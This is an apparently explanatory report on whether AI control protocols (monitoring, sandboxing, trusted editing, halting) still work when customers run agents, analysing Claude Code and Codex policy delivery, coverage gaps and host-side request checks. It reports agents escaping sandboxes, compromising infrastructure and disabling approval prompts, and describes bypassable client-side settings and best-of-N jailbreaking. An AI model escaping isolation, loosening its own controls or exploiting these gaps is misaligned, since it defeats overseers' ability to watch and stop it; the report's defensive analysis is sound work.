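# Which AI control protocols still work when the customer runs the system

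## What do control protocols assume about who runs the system?

An AI agent is a language model that a program sets to work on a task. The program, called the agent loop, scaffold or harness, sends the model the task, carries out the action the model's output specifies, such as opening a file or running a command, returns the result, and repeats until the work ends. An AI control protocol is a set of procedures for limiting the harm such an agent can do, designed without assuming that the model is well-intentioned. It is a separate safeguard from alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, and should still limit the damage if alignment has failed and nobody has noticed.

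Researchers have mostly designed these protocols for a developer that both trains and runs the model. But commercial agents often run on a customer's laptops and servers, through a cloud company, or inside a product from an integrator (a company that builds the model into something it sells). Each of these parties may have only some of the powers that a protocol needs.

### Monitoring, sandboxing and trusted editing

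Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in its invoicing program. The agent has to read and edit the source code, run the tests and submit the change. A badly behaved model could use the same access to copy customer records to an outside address or leave a hidden weakness in the login code.

Monitoring means having people or software review an agent's inputs, outputs and actions, and flag or block them when needed. In the invoice task, a second model might read every command before it runs and hold back any that opens the customer database, since a rounding error gives the agent no reason to open it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), monitors can watch a system's inputs, its outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and its internal processing.

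A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the files, networks and credentials available to code the agent runs. For the invoice fix, it would need only a copy of the source code and some made-up test invoices. The real customer records are not there to copy, so nobody has to judge whether a command looks suspicious. But most useful work needs some access to real systems, and any access the agent is given for its job could also let it get out of the sandbox.

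In trusted editing, a weaker but more trusted model corrects the stronger model's output before it takes effect. The strong agent writes the invoice patch, and the weaker model removes or rewrites anything not needed to fix the rounding error. The company gets a usable patch, whereas a monitor would have given it a warning. But the weaker model is a less able programmer and may miss a subtle flaw. Casper and Mindermann treat the broader idea, in which people and relatively trusted weaker systems oversee smarter untrusted ones, as an open research problem. They add that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing models either.

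Developers increasingly combine several safeguards so that the failure of one does less harm, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

### Five conditions

All of these protocols assume that the operator, the party that runs the agent, can see what the agent does, intercept an action before it takes effect, fix the configuration, halt the agent, and update the controls.

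Monitoring can cover more or less of what an agent does. A reviewer who gets only the finished invoice patch will miss a copy of the database that the agent made along the way. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from ChatGPT developer OpenAI, describes a monitor that covers much more. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible concerns to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the whole sequence of events. Only a party that runs the model can read its internal activity. The monitoring also takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

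Without interception, monitoring can only audit what the agent has already done. An audit may usefully show that the agent sent customer records away, but only after they are gone. Trusted editing depends entirely on interception, because another model must be able to change a patch after it is written and before it is used. The natural place to intercept is the agent loop, where each request from the model waits for the program to carry it out.

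Fixing the configuration means setting the agent's tools, permissions and network rules and keeping them unchanged. Users in a hurry may loosen them, and so may the agent. When OpenAI replayed some of its earlier deployments under improved monitoring, one of the low-severity actions that slipped through was a model starting a second coding session with approval prompts switched off, which its task did not require.

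An operator may detect a problem and still fail to stop it promptly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports a case from 20 September 2026 in which an agent in a training sandbox got through incomplete network filtering and began consulting a chatbot on the public internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm roughly 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member responded three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

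Controls also go out of date, sometimes within one generation of models. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) gives an example from ordinary engineering. One of Anthropic's Claude models tended to rush its work as it neared the limit of the text it could process at once, so engineers added periodic resets to the agent loop. A later model did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed and only reduced efficiency. A monitor tuned to the behavior of last year's model could become outdated in the same way, with worse results, so someone must be able to replace it.

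The protocols depend on the five conditions to different degrees. A sandbox can contain an agent that nobody is watching, if the sandbox is configured correctly and its configuration doesn't change. Monitoring depends most on being able to see what the agent does, but it also requires the ability to intercept its actions or halt it. Trusted editing requires seeing the agent's output and reliably controlling the point where that output takes effect.

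### OpenAI's internal practice as a baseline

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes what a developer does with these powers when it holds all of them. The developer combines alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then external deployment.

During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports three barriers around this work: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways through these barriers. It also monitors everything its frontier models produce in research, and a job stops automatically if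 a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI halts jobs through one central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connecting every research workload that calls a model, and says the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision to stop a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time that job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and refuses. The delay comes from a temporary store of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is working to shorten it.

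Two features of this design matter to anyone who hopes to copy it elsewhere. First, the check sits in the layer that runs the model, so a halt works even if a researcher didn't build a stop function into their program. Second, the system is fail-closed, which means that if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the model software refuses requests until the service returns.

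OpenAI applies only part of this arrangement to its products. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it relies on alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it is stricter in research because the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes use far larger set-ups than customers do (10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

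The reason about unfinished safety training is strong, but the point about unwatched actions applies equally to a large customer whose agents work through the night. There is also some tension in the scheme, because the same document concedes, for the research stage, that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm. Control protocols exist for that situation, yet OpenAI does not apply its strictest ones once the model is released to customers. The ability to halt a model seems to carry over best to customer deployments. OpenAI says, in 凤凰网's report, that its customer-facing service is more centralised than its research systems and that it can already take a deployed model offline.

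### Four deployments

Customers can run an agent in four broad ways, which differ in how much of the system has moved out of the developer's hands.

In a fully hosted deployment, the developer runs the model, the agent loop and the environment where tools run. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents service works this way by default, and the customer defines the task, tools and guardrails. Every model call, tool call and result goes into a log that the agent's process can add to but not rewrite. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says customers can fetch the full history and interrupt an agent while it runs.

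In a split deployment, the developer runs the model and the agent loop, while tools run on the customer's infrastructure. Anthropic offers this option, which *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes. Claude requests a tool call, a program on the customer's machine carries it out, and the result goes back to Anthropic so that Claude can decide what to do next. The customer may rent this infrastructure from another company. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, supplies the sandboxes and controls the outgoing traffic.

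In a customer-run agent, the customer or an integrator runs the agent loop and calls a model hosted by the developer or a cloud company. This is the oldest of the four arrangements. When Anthropic opened Claude to outside programmers in 2023, the service took in a prompt and returned a completion, and the customer's software decided what happened next. Many customers now run a loop that Anthropic wrote and packages as the Claude Agent SDK. Anthropic has more recently added an option to run the whole Managed Agents service on the customer's infrastructure, which also counts as a customer-run agent as long as Anthropic or a cloud company still hosts the model.

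In a customer-run model, the customer runs everything, including an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The table shows who holds each condition. "Host" means the developer or cloud company that runs the model.

| Condition | Fully hosted | Split | Customer-run agent | Customer-run model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See what the agent does | Developer; customer through the log | Developer sees tool calls and results; customer sees its own machines | Customer; host sees requests and responses | Customer |
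| Intercept an action | Developer | Both | Customer; host can only withhold a response | Customer |
| Fix the configuration | Customer, within the developer's options | Customer for agent and sandbox; developer for the loop | Customer | Customer |
| Halt the agent | Both | Both | Customer; host can cut off the model | Customer |
| Update the controls | Developer | Developer for the loop; customer for the sandbox | Customer; host for controls on the model | Customer |

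"Both" under halting covers two different acts. The developer can stop the model from making further requests, but a script the agent has already started on the customer's server keeps running until someone there ends it. How much the host can see of a customer-run agent also depends on the contract, since some customers have zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request.

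"Customer" can also mean several companies. Notion, which makes workplace software, runs its Custom Agents on Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic operates the agent loop, Notion builds the product around it, and a team at a third company gives the agent tasks. That team may have very little say over the configuration, even though its files are the ones at risk.

### What it means for a protocol to survive

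A control protocol survives a move to a customer's systems if the conditions it relies on are still in place, whoever now holds them. A protocol can meet this standard and still fail, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running everything on its own side of the isolation boundary. A customer that holds the same five conditions has the means to control an agent but may not use them well.

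Whoever detects a problem also has to be able to reach someone who can stop it. If the developer sees a suspicious tool call but only the customer can kill the process behind it, the developer has to warn someone at the customer's company who has the authority to act. The September incident took two and a half hours to end, even though it was handled inside a single firm and the alert was acknowledged within minutes.

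A control protocol can still work for the customer when it no longer fully works for the developer. Suppose the customer in the invoice agent example runs the loop itself, logs every command and blocks all outgoing traffic except calls to the model. The customer still has monitoring and sandboxing, perhaps better than a hosted service would offer. But the developer loses most of the monitoring, because it cannot see the logs, tell whether anyone reads them, or find out if the customer later drops the traffic rule.

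The distinction matters because the customer and the developer want different things from a control. The customer wants its own records and software kept safe. The developer also has to worry about customers who intend harm, and about the model misbehaving in similar ways at a hundred customers, each of which would see at most one odd event. OpenAI counts the ability to gather evidence across several accounts as an advantage of its investigations after release, and no single customer can do this. A control that the customer operates also cannot do much to protect outsiders from that customer.

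In a fully hosted deployment, by contrast, the developer still meets nearly all the conditions that control protocols assume, while the customer depends on the log it receives and on the developer's willingness to act. OpenAI's policy paper proposes that governments require model developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that serve models or applications to end users) and users each to secure the systems they control. When the customer runs the model, that leaves nearly all of the security work to the customer, and any protocols that still work do so only for the customer.

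## How are enterprise agents configured, and does a central policy reach them all?

In all four deployments described above, the customer sets at least part of the agent's configuration. It can use those settings to limit what its agents do, provided it knows which agents it has and can apply its rules to all of them. Field studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many companies lack a complete list of their agents. Whether the rules reach an agent depends on how the product delivers its settings. The best-documented product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, leaves several gaps for the customer to fill.

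### What researchers find in real configurations

The most direct evidence comes from configuration files that developers have published. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent set-ups on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for two kinds of risky declaration. The first names a tool package without fixing its version, so a later download may bring in different code. The second approves a broad class of commands in advance, such as any Python program, so the agent can run them without asking.

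At least one of these problems appeared in 409 set-ups (15.4%). Unfixed versions were the more common problem, appearing in about a quarter of the set-ups that used MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. Broad advance approvals appeared in 6.2% of all set-ups.

These figures describe public projects, many of which advertise their agent tooling, and private company code may look better or worse. They also describe what the files contain, which is not always what an agent is allowed to do. The researchers first counted one kind of approval for a file-search command as dangerous because the command can launch other programs. They removed 62 findings after learning that Claude Code's approval rules exclude the dangerous forms. An auditor therefore needs to know how the agent software interprets a configuration file as well as what the file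 contains.

Many organisations instead write their policy in ordinary language, in a file that the agent loop gives the model along with the task. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as the usual way to give coding agents a policy. Such a file can be useful guidance, but it isn't a control in the sense used here, because it works only if the model follows it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, only 14.5% of which specified any security or governance constraints.

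Two small interview studies add some detail on company practice. Of the five participants in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), two worked under formal guidelines for AI tools, and the other three had informal arrangements or no explicit rules. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 32 people in leadership roles at 27 organisations. Nearly all of them described staff using public chatbots without approval, but they reported no evidence of unapproved agents.

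### Inventories, identities, logs and enforcement

Polls of security staff cover many more companies and report more pessimistic results, but most come from interested parties. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025, with funding from Strata Identity. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the association's January 2026 survey of 228 people, which Aembit funded. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey of another 418 people that January, with funding from Token Security. All three sponsors sell software for managing agents' identities or access, and all three helped write the questions.

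In the Strata survey, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. In the Token survey, 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent during the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. The association's headline was that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which overstates the result because a company may have dealt with the agents it found. A company that searches carefully will also find more agents than one that never looks.

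The poll results differ greatly from the academic interviews, perhaps partly because the samples differ. Senior managers can also only report the agents they have heard of. Measurements of machines partly support the polls. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of the developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The figure comes from a vendor, but it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or confidence.

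Written policy is more common than the ability to enforce it. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) summarises a poll by the accounting and consulting firm EY of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents on their systems, and 47% acknowledged that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

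Amazon's cloud business, AWS, heard a possible reason in its interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some companies still apply reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. Some teams stop asking for approval if a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

Giving each agent its own identity lets a company tell the agent's actions from a person's and shut off one agent without disturbing anything else. In the Aembit survey, which allowed several answers, 36% gave agents dedicated identities, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents work under an employee's identity. Baron also reports that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" agents' actions from people's. That figure includes everyone who did not choose the top answer, "very clearly", so it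 probably overstates the problem.

Answers about logging depend heavily on the wording. In the Strata survey, 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all environments. In the Aembit survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of organisations can audit every agent action. A company that can trace most actions in most places could truthfully answer no to one of these questions and yes to another.

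The polls agree more closely on enforcement. In the Token survey, when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of organisations require human approval, 24% log the action, and only 11% block it automatically. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, 23% enforce AI security at the point of action, 31% rely mainly on written rules and staff compliance, and 11% have nothing. In the Aembit survey, 22% applied their access rules to agents very consistently and 32% mostly consistently.

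The polls' sponsors profit from alarming numbers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But even if the problem is half as large as the polls suggest, many companies have agents that no central policy covers. These companies often have policies for intercepting agents' actions but don't carry them out, and any monitoring they do happens after the agents have acted.

### How a policy reaches Claude Code

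Claude Code's agent loop usually runs on a developer's own computer and calls a Claude model that Anthropic or a cloud company hosts. In most cases, then, the customer runs the agent, even though Anthropic wrote the loop. An organisation's administrators can impose managed settings, which override users' own settings. These can forbid the agent to read certain files, restrict its tools and network access, or remove the mode in which it works without asking permission. Removing that mode guards against the lapse OpenAI found in its own replayed deployments.

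Anthropic documents four ways for these settings to reach a machine. Claude Code checks them in this order:

1. **Remote settings.** An administrator edits the policy in the claude.ai web console, and each copy of Claude Code fetches it at startup and then hourly. A company can also deliver remote settings from a server of its own, called a Claude apps gateway.
2. **Operating-system policy.** The company's device-management software writes the policy to a protected part of macOS or Windows.
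3. **A settings file.** The company places the file in a system directory on the machine.
4. **The user's part of the Windows registry.** Users can change this without administrator rights, so Claude Code normally reads it only when none of the other three is present.

By default, Claude Code takes the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores nearly everything in the others. Suppose a security team installs a file on every laptop that forbids the agent to read the payroll folder, and a colleague later uses the web console to set a default model for the company. On laptops that fetch the console policy, Claude Code applies the default model and drops the payroll rule. It shows no warning, although a status command lists the sources it skipped.

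A few settings are exceptions to this rule. For example, the lock that limits the agent to approved network addresses applies if any administrator's source turns it on. Administrators can also tell Claude Code to merge all their sources, which keeps the payroll rule in force. They have to turn on merging in the highest-ranked source they use, so a file on the laptop cannot add settings to a console policy that doesn't allow merging. Merging also brings in permissions from the lower-ranked sources, so Anthropic advises using it only when administrators control all of them.

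Most changes to the console policy reach running sessions within about an hour, but some, such as new hooks, need the developer's consent first. Hooks are scripts that run at set points in the agent's work, and a company could use one to record every file edit. Because hooks execute commands on the developer's machine, Claude Code shows the developer a dialog before it accepts new ones from the console in an interactive session, and it exits if the developer refuses. A company can therefore update hooks centrally, but the update may have to wait for the developer's approval.

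### When the settings cannot be fetched

If Claude Code cannot reach Anthropic's server at startup, it normally uses the last copy of the console policy that it saved. If the machine has never fetched the policy, Claude Code starts without it and displays a warning. Any policy stored on the device still applies. In the terms used for OpenAI's Control Room, this is a fail-open design, although the saved copy reduces how often Claude Code runs without the console policy.

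Even when the first fetch succeeds, a session can run briefly without the policy's restrictions. Anthropic says that when a developer signs in at startup, Claude Code waits up to five seconds for the policy. If the policy hasn't arrived by then, or on any other first start without a saved copy, Claude Code opens the session while the fetch continues, and the restrictions take effect once the policy arrives.

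Administrators can make Claude Code fail closed with a setting called forceRemoteSettingsRefresh, which requires it to fetch a fresh policy before each session and exit if it can't. The setting stays in the saved copy of the policy, so the requirement persists on the machine. To protect the first launch, before the console has delivered anything, the company has to put the same setting in its device policy or settings file. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement on some Team and Enterprise logins.

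With fail-closed startup, a network fault between the company and Anthropic stops developers from starting new sessions. A bank whose agents can touch payment systems may accept losing a morning's work this way, while a small design studio will probably prefer the default. Fail-closed startup also makes policy delivery more reliable only for sessions that fetch the console policy. Other sessions start without waiting for it, which is a more important limitation than the lost work.

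Claude Code is stricter about a damaged policy than about a missing one. If a managed settings file exists but is malformed, Claude Code won't start, even when another source has a valid policy. If a single restrictive switch has an unreadable value, it generally treats the switch as on. If it cannot read a list of forbidden actions at all, it also does not grant the permissions that the administrator wrote beside that list.

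A missing file, by contrast, causes no error, because Claude Code can't detect that the file should be there and runs without it. A company is likely to hear about a typing mistake within minutes from developers who can't work, but a laptop that never received the policy could go unnoticed for months. The company's device-management software, or someone with an accurate list of machines, has to check for missing policies.

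Anthropic has made a few exceptions so that an administrator's mistake doesn't stop Claude Code across a whole company. For example, one setting prevents Claude Code from starting when its sandbox is unavailable. If an administrator enters an invalid value for this setting, Claude Code ignores it instead of applying the strict value.

### Sessions that the console does not reach

The console policy requires a direct connection to Anthropic's own service, so sessions that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, the three large cloud companies' services for hosted models, do not fetch it. A company that moves its developers from Anthropic's service to Bedrock keeps the same agent and can keep the same model, but it loses the console policy. Anthropic notes that the separate admin settings controlling which models an enterprise customer's staff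 may use don't apply on the cloud services either.

Policy set at claude.ai can also miss automated jobs. Software companies commonly run these jobs to build and test new code, and some now call Claude Code. These sessions are the least likely to have a person watching. Such a job often uses a key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for programmers. The key belongs to a Console organisation, which is separate from the company's claude.ai organisation even when the same people run both. The job therefore receives whatever policy the Console organisation has, not the rules that administrators wrote at claude.ai.

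Cowork is an agent in the Claude Desktop app that works on folders the user connects. It runs on Claude Code, but Anthropic says it never fetches the Claude Code policy from the console, even when the user signs in with an Enterprise account. When Cowork runs on the user's machine, it normally reads the policy stored on the device instead. If the company requires Cowork to run inside a full virtual machine, the device policy isn't present there. Remote sessions run on Anthropic's machines and have no device policy to read.

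Turning on the virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly from the laptop, but the company loses the managed settings that limit what the agent may do inside it. One central rule still applies wherever Cowork runs. When a user adds a plugin source on claude.ai or through Cowork's settings, claude.ai checks it against the company's approved and blocked lists.

Policy files on a developer's laptop don't reach Claude Code sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, although the console policy does. Neither route alone is enough for a company that uses both cloud sessions and Bedrock, because the console policy doesn't reach Bedrock.

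Anthropic advises companies with several providers to configure the console for claude.ai users and install a file or operating-system policy for everyone else. A file works with any provider. For automated jobs, a company can put a file on the machines that run them or give the jobs a sign-in token from its claude.ai organisation, which brings them under the console policy.

For developers on the cloud services, a gateway can replace the file. They sign in to the company's gateway, which takes the place of Anthropic's server in sending them managed settings. Claude Code normally exits if it cannot get the settings from the gateway at startup, so the gateway is fail-closed from the beginning. Anthropic says the gateway also records every request with the employee's identity. But the company has to run the server itself, and an outage stops new sessions.

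### A fleet of 1,000 sessions

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 Claude sessions on a typical day. Developers who sign in through claude.ai run 600 of them, all on company laptops. Another 250 sessions use Claude Code through Bedrock, 100 are automated jobs with Console keys, and 50 are remote Cowork sessions. The table shows how many of these sessions receive a central policy from the company.

| Type of session | Sessions | Console alone | Console plus a file on machines and job runners |
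|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signed in through claude.ai | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Through Amazon Bedrock | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Automated jobs with Console keys | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Remote Cowork | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **600 (60%)** | **950 (95%)** |

The file raises coverage from 60% to 95%. It also serves as a fallback on laptops that have never fetched the console policy. A gateway for the Bedrock developers would instead raise coverage to 850 sessions, or 85%, and the automated jobs would still need a file or a different sign-in.

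The 95% figure includes every session that gets some central policy, which may not be the one the security team intended. If the team puts all its restrictions in the file and the console contains only a default model, the 600 claude.ai sessions use the console policy and ignore most of the file. The restrictions then reach only the 250 Bedrock sessions and the 100 jobs, which is 35% of the total. To get back to 95%, the company has to put the same restrictions in both places or turn on merging.

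The remaining 50 sessions need a different kind of control. The company could limit the data and accounts it connects to remote Cowork, or keep sensitive work out of it. The importance of these sessions depends on their access as well as their number, so 50 sessions that can read the finance team's documents may deserve more attention than 250 that edit a public website.

The total of 1,000 also assumes that the company has counted every session, though few companies in the surveys had a live inventory. If employees run another 100 sessions that nobody has counted and no policy reaches, the true figure is 950 out of 1,100, or 86%, but the company's dashboard would still show 95%.

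### A client-side control

Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". The program on the developer's machine both fetches and enforces the policy, so enforcement depends on that program and its environment staying as the developer's company intended. Anthropic warns that on a device the company doesn't manage, a user can bypass the settings without administrator rights.

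Device policies offer more protection, because the operating system can stop ordinary users from changing them. But some developers are administrators on their own machines and can edit the policy. Device-management software can reinstall the policy on a schedule, which limits how long a change lasts. No version of managed settings covers other software, so the policy doesn't apply to a developer who calls the same Claude model from a different tool. A company that wants to control all use of a model also needs restrictions on its network and on who holds keys.

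Anthropic wrote most of this documentation with employees in mind, but a control protocol also has to consider the agent. An agent on a laptop generally works with its user's permissions, so it may be able to change any setting the user can change, unless a sandbox prevents it. Whether a policy is protected therefore matters even in a company that trusts all its staff. OpenAI's Control Room avoids this problem by keeping its check out of the agent's reach. Most settings on a customer-run agent have no equivalent check, because the company that hosts the model cannot tell which files or commands the agent uses until they appear in a request.

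### How Codex differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also runs on developers' machines and has a similar system of central settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which Codex reapplies at the next launch. A rule that matters for safety therefore belongs in the requirements.

Codex reads requirements from three sources: OpenAI's cloud service, device management on macOS, and a file in a system directory. When two sources set the same field, the cloud service takes priority, then device management, then the file. Codex merges them field by field, so a lower source can fill in any field a higher one leaves blank. In the payroll example, a colleague who set one unrelated option in the cloud policy would leave the file's restriction in place. This seems a safer default than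 Claude Code's, since an incomplete policy can't replace a complete one.

The cloud policy itself has an exception. Administrators can write different requirements for different groups of users, but when an employee belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first group rule that matches. If the first rule restricts the sandbox and the second requires approval prompts, someone in both groups gets only the sandbox restriction.

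Codex fetches cloud requirements on what OpenAI calls a "best-effort" basis. It uses a saved copy if that copy is valid and has not expired, and otherwise tries to download a new one. If that download fails, Codex carries on without the cloud requirements, according to the June 2026 documentation. *Cache cloud requirements* (gt-oai, 2026), a note accompanying a change to Codex's code, gives the saved copy a lifetime of one hour.

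Together, these rules would leave Codex more exposed than Claude Code during a long outage, because Claude Code keeps using its saved policy through network failures. A system file with the same requirements would remove most of that difference. This behavior can change between releases, so an administrator who depends on it should test the installed version with the network disconnected.

The two companies take much the same view of tampering. Codex signs its saved policy to prevent casual changes, but gt-oai writes that "determined circumvention is outside of our threat model". Both products help a company give consistent rules to cooperative employees. Stopping a determined user, or an agent that behaves like one, requires a barrier outside the program.

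The rules that apply to Codex also depend on how a developer signs in. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, someone who signs in with ChatGPT is subject to the permissions and data rules of the company's ChatGPT workspace, while someone who uses an API key is subject to the API organisation's data settings. Codex fetches its cloud requirements through a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise sign-in, so an automated job that uses an API key probably falls outside them, much as Claude Code jobs with Console keys do.

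### What is on by default

Companies that never configure their agents run them on the default settings. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, a guide from a security vendor, says that local use of Codex is on by default for new enterprise customers. An administrator who hasn't evaluated it yet has to turn it off. OpenAI advises administrators to check, before a broad rollout, whether each role in the workspace may use its agents locally, in the cloud, or both.

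Detailed logging, by contrast, is off by default, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that Codex can export records of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. A company that keeps both defaults will have agents on its laptops but no detailed record of what they do there.

An administrator can turn on the export through the managed defaults, but users can change those during a session. PromptArmor suggests an administrator-controlled hook in the requirements instead. That takes more work, because Codex enforces the instruction to run the hook but does not deliver the script, so the company has to install it on each machine.

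Enterprise customers can also download logs from OpenAI's Compliance API. The logs include the text of prompts and responses, the user, the time and the model, according to OpenAI's *Governance*. PromptArmor reports that they leave out local sessions, quoting OpenAI's statement that usage in local environments "is not available". This is a serious gap for anyone investigating an incident, because local sessions have the most direct access to an employee's files.

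AWS's *Analyzing OpenAI Codex Usage with CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry* tells Amazon Bedrock customers to authenticate with their AWS credentials instead of Codex's normal login. Without a ChatGPT sign-in, Codex can't receive OpenAI's cloud requirements, so the customer has to rely on device management or a system file. AWS supplies a ready-made dashboard for usage and tool activity, but the customer has to configure Codex to send data to it for each developer or team.

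| | Claude Code, claude.ai sign-in | Codex, ChatGPT sign-in | Either agent on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from the developer's console | On Team and Enterprise plans | On Business and Enterprise plans | None |
| Policy from the customer's machines | Available | Available | Available, and needed unless Claude Code uses a gateway |
| Several policies at once | Highest-ranked source only; merging optional | Merged field by field | Same rules as for each agent elsewhere |
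| Console policy cannot be fetched | Saved copy, or start without it; fail-closed optional | Unexpired saved copy, or start without it (June 2026) | Does not apply; a Claude gateway is normally fail-closed at startup |

The cloud company therefore hosts the model in place of the developer but does not take over delivering policy. A customer that buys Claude or Codex through Amazon may get simpler billing and keep its data with a familiar supplier, but it has to build more of its own configuration and monitoring.

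Companies that use both agents have to do this work twice. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* notes that each product has its own settings format and names for similar permissions. Administrators must therefore translate every rule and keep the versions consistent. In a scan cited by *Detecting Shadow AI*, 43% of developers ran at least two AI coding environments. For them, a policy that reaches every copy of Claude Code still covers only part of what agents do on their machines.

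## Can the developer monitor traffic that the customer keeps?

An agent on a customer's machines still has to call its model. Unless the customer also runs the model, those calls go to the developer or cloud company that hosts it. Even a laptop without managed settings sends its prompts there, so the host can monitor agents that the customer has lost track of. How much the host can learn depends on whether anyone keeps the traffic after the model has answered. For much of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers argued over who should keep it.

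### Checks on a single request

A request-level check examines a prompt, a response or both while the host is still processing them. The checker is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as harmful and harmless. If it flags the content, the host can refuse the request or withhold the response. Anthropic takes a milder approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. According to AWS, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health.

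These checks can run wherever the model runs. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter that Google runs to detect images of child sexual abuse in requests to Claude. This filter is separate from the safety filters that come with Anthropic's models, so requests sent to Claude through Google go through both companies' filters.

Checks on individual requests still work under zero data retention, because the classifier finishes before the host discards the text. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the classifier's results to enforce its usage policy. Repeated flags on one account could show that somebody keeps trying the same forbidden thing, but requests that look harmless leave almost no record.

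A single request can also contain much of a session's history, because a model keeps no memory between calls and an agent loop normally resends the conversation so far, including earlier commands and their results, with each request. A check on the fortieth request of a coding session may therefore cover much of the previous thirty-nine.

Amazon's Bedrock service began a limited preview of checks that use a session's history on 29 November 2026. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the customer's application sends Bedrock the model's instructions and the session's earlier turns, and Bedrock selects the parts relevant to the latest request. The application can then stop a tool call before it runs, ask the user to confirm it, or log it. Because these checks can prevent an action, they are closer to the monitoring that control protocols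 assume than most of what a host offers. But the customer's application decides what history to send and what to do with the result, and each new session starts with an empty history.

### Patterns across sessions and accounts

Some attacks are spread over so many requests that they can't be detected from any single one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A request-level check examines each prompt separately, so it misses the pattern, but software that can compare the prompts will find many near-copies from one account, perhaps long before the 300th.

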